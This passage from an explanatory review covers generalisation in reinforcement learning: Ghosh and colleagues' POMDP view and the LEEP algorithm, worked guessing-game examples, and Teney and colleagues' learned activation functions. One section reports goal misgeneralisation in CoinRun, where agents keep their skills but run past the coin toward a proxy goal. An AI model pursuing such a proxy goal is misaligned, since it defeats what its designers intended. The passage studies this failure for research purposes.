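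The robot can see everything in the new zoo, including the map, but it doesn't know how to read the map, because the training zoos are consistent with many ways of reading maps. Ghosh and colleagues describe this uncertainty with a prior over possible environments, which the training data narrow down to a posterior. From the agent's point of view, each test episode is like being placed in an environment drawn from the posterior without being told which one. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the true state. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time.

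Two standard facts about POMDPs then apply to generalisation. The best policy may need memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. If the agent has no memory, the best policy may have to be random. Ordinary algorithms do not push the agent towards either kind of policy, because a fully observed environment always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory.

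A policy can be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a poor choice. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with an example that has two actions, "stay" and "switch". Suppose switching earns 1 per step in 99% of the environments that fit the training data and loses 199 per step in the rest, while staying always earns 0. An agent that always switches loses 1 per step on average, and one that flips a coin loses 0.5. The best policy is to always stay, which is exactly as simple as always switching, so a preference for simplicity would neither help nor hurt here.

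### Guessing between two labels

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument with a guessing game. An agent sees a photograph of an item of clothing and has to say which of ten categories it belongs to. Each wrong guess costs 1 point, and the agent keeps guessing about the same photograph until it is right or has used 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 photographs with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. On a new photograph, this agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer for all 20 guesses.

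Two variants with the same training performance did better on new photographs. One guessed at random after its first mistake. The other tried each label once, from most to least likely according to a classifier. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this process of elimination is optimal when the classifier's probabilities are right.

Suppose there are two possible labels, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and no limit on guesses. An agent that always guesses the more likely label never finishes 40% of episodes. An agent that alternates, starting with the more likely label, needs one guess 60% of the time and two otherwise, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses.

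An agent without memory has to use the same probabilities at every guess. If it picks the likelier label with probability q, the average number of guesses is

0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q/(1 − q) = √(0.6/0.4) ≈ 1.22, so q ≈ 0.55. In general, the best memoryless rule chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. The options compare as follows:

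| Rule | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always pick the likelier label | No finite average |
| Flip a fair coin each time | 2 |
| Pick the likelier label 60% of the time | 2 |
| Pick the likelier label 55% of the time | 1.98 |
| Start with the likelier label, then alternate | 1.4 |

Tuning the random rule hardly improves on a fair coin, while remembering one guess saves almost 30%.

The best rule is also simple if simplicity means compressibility. Its alternating guesses have the same pattern as the path that alternated between up and right, with an entropy rate of zero, whereas the best memoryless rule adds 0.99 bits of randomness per guess. A sequence prior would therefore favour alternation over random guessing. The example supports using memory and counts against complexity measures that penalise it, such as excess entropy, but not against compressible behaviour.

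However, repeating one label forever is even easier to compress, and training may give the agent no reason to avoid it. If the agent has learned to label every training photograph, its first guess is always right, so it never makes a second. Neither the reward nor a complexity penalty then affects what it would do after a mistake. A designer who wants sensible second guesses has to let the agent make mistakes during training, for example by including photographs that its classifier has not learned.

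The argument may also explain why extra randomness worked so well on CoinRun. A random policy eventually tries something else when its first choice fails, so it is less likely to get stuck. But the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is. If the two labels had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the best memoryless rule would pick the likelier one 91% of the time instead of 55%. A fixed entropy bonus does not adjust for this uncertainty, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can produce policies that are arbitrarily worse than the best.

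They suggest that the noise in information bottlenecks may help for a similar reason, since an agent with a noisy view has to learn a policy that works under uncertainty. If so, some of the gains Igl and Lu reported would come from noise rather than simplicity. In Igl's experiments, agents did better when they collected data with the bottleneck's noise switched off, so acting on noisy representations cannot be the main benefit. But mixing noisy and noise-free gradients worked better than using noise-free gradients alone, so the noise helped during learning.

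### Penalising disagreement between policies

Ghosh and colleagues turned their argument into an algorithm called LEEP, which trains four policies together:

1. It draws a random sample of the training levels for each policy, with replacement, so the samples overlap but differ.
2. It trains each policy on its own sample with PPO.
3. It combines the four policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
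4. It penalises each policy for its KL divergence from the combined policy.

At test time, the agent acts with the combined policy. It behaves almost deterministically where the four policies agree and more randomly where they disagree, so the amount of randomness reflects how much the training levels leave undecided.

The KL penalty can also be read as a preference for simplicity, although Ghosh and colleagues do not present it that way. In any state, the average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information between the action and the identity of the policy, which measures how much the action depends on the sample of levels. LEEP therefore penalises something close to information about the training set, which the theorem of Bassily and colleagues requires to be small. No one has shown that LEEP's penalty is enough for a similar guarantee.

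Ghosh and colleagues trained LEEP and PPO on 200 levels of four Procgen games, with five seeds each. On new levels, LEEP scored significantly higher than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish, with a smaller generalisation gap in all four. When they used only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell during training until it was worse than its initial random policy's, but LEEP's did not.

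Part of LEEP's gain came from having several policies. In Maze, a mixture of separately trained policies did better than PPO, but not as well as LEEP. Distral, an older method that also penalises disagreement, learned faster on the training levels but did not improve generalisation in the same way. Its policies learn separate tasks, while each LEEP policy learns from a sample of the full range of levels. How the designer divides the levels therefore seems to matter as much as the penalty.

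### Running past the coin

In all these tests, the reward still measures what the designer wants, and a failing agent scores badly. An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

The standard example comes from CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right during training, so running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents this way, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they often went past the coin without taking it.

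A common explanation is that running right is the simpler goal. This is plausible, but most of the measures in earlier sections cannot support it. On the training levels, an agent that runs right and one that fetches the coin may take the same actions. They then have the same entropy rate, compressed length, and mutual information between state and action, so a penalty on any of these would not favour either policy. The two policies can differ only in their written description or in the information they take from their observations.

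How much shorter "go right" is to describe than "go towards the coin" depends on the language. Both policies have to recognise obstacles and jump over them. In a language with a ready-made word for the coin's position, the two descriptions are about equally long. A network that starts from pixels has no built-in representation of that position, so it would have to learn a coin detector, whereas it can favour the "right" action by adjusting a single number in its output layer.

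Another possible explanation is how the agent learns. CoinRun scrolls, so in a long level the coin is out of sight until the character gets near it. At most steps, the agent receives credit for moving right while no coin is visible, and by the time the coin appears, running right already works. The agent could therefore learn to run right even if both rules had equally short descriptions. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the coin in view throughout, or by replacing it with an object that is much easier or harder to recognise.

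Both explanations depend on the training levels being ambiguous. The description-length theory of Marty and colleagues shows why adding more levels of the same kind would not help. An ideal compressor drops a shortcut only when doing so saves bits overall. They note that more varied training environments can lead it to drop the shortcut sooner by making the shortcut less accurate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "fetch the coin" takes 200 more bits to describe than "run right", and that "run right" costs 10 extra bits on each level where the coin is somewhere else. The number of levels needed before the compressor switches is then:

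| Levels with the coin somewhere else | Extra cost of "run right", average per level | Levels before the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | Never |
| 0.2% | 0.02 bits | 10,000 |
| 2% | 0.2 bits | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 bit | 200 |

The theory is about supervised learning, and an agent's training differs from that, but the first row does not depend on the differences. If the coin never moves, no amount of data can distinguish the two goals. The Occam bound does not help either, because it only covers new levels where the coin is also at the far right.

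The cheese-seeking mouse of 2026 is the closest evidence from reinforcement learning that complexity affects which goal an agent learns, since it learned the simpler goal first. But the cheese was often away from the corner, so the more complex goal earned more reward, and the mouse eventually learned it. On CoinRun's training levels, the two goals earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the agent toward the more complex one.

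A bottleneck on observations could make the problem worse. If the agent can earn full training reward without using the coin's position, leaving the coin out of the representation saves bits. The bottleneck would then remove the object the designer cares about, just as it removes an irrelevant background from a driving agent's representation.

### When more complex functions do better

Research on supervised learning tests more directly whether networks are sometimes too strongly biased towards simple functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed this bias by changing the activation function, which each unit in a network applies to its input. Most networks use ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had attributed much of the bias towards simple functions to ReLU.

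Teney and colleagues used an algorithm to design the curve, which they represented as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve performance on validation data. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so that the curve would suit the task rather than one particular network.

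To measure complexity, they moved along a straight line between two training inputs and added up every change in the network's output. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again scores 3. They found improvements from more complex functions in four kinds of task:

- **Regression.** Networks had to predict the number of an image's category as a quantity. Learned curves improved accuracy, and more complex functions were more accurate.
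- **Tables of data.** On 16 datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which can change their answer abruptly at a threshold. Learned curves closed this gap. The best level of complexity differed between datasets, and for some it was low.
- **Shortcuts.** Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either one revealed the label. A ReLU network used only the digit. A different curve could shift the preference towards the photograph, although with enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the digit.
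- **Arithmetic.** Networks learned operations such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. On that task, learned curves made training about ten times faster. A single curve shared by 22 such tasks gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

On four standard image classification datasets, however, learned curves gave little or no improvement. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a curve much like GeLU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU. Teney and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple functions works well on average but is not best for every task.

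### How far the supervised results apply to policies

The arithmetic tasks use a function that is complex by Teney's measure but simple by description length. Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27 is a short rule, yet its output jumps every time the sum reaches a multiple of 27. A policy that alternates its action from one position to the next would also count as complex by Teney's measure, although its rule is short. The arithmetic results are therefore evidence against always preferring smooth functions, but they provide little evidence about preferring short descriptions or repetitive actions.

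The regression result is most relevant to the critic in reinforcement learning, which predicts a quantity, expected return. This return can change abruptly, for example at the edge of a cliff, and a network that prefers smooth functions would blur the change. However, the SimBa results suggest that this preference can still help, perhaps because a smooth critic makes training more stable even when the true values have sharp edges.

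Whether ReLU's bias suits the actor depends largely on the observations. Choosing one of Procgen's 15 actions from a screen image resembles image classification, where ReLU's bias was close to the best available. A robot's joint angles, speeds and contact sensor readings are more like tabular data, with a few separate quantities, some of which should change the action abruptly, as when a foot touches the ground. Learned activation functions might help such a policy, but this needs to be tested in experiments on robots, because a policy's mistakes also change which states it sees next.

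Teney and colleagues use validation data to choose how complex the function should be, and this part of their method does carry over. A designer can set β or a complexity weight in the same way, with separate sets of levels for training, for choosing the weight and for the final test. If the coin could realistically move or the physics could change, the validation levels should include such changes, because levels that match the training set cannot show that the penalty has removed something the agent will need.
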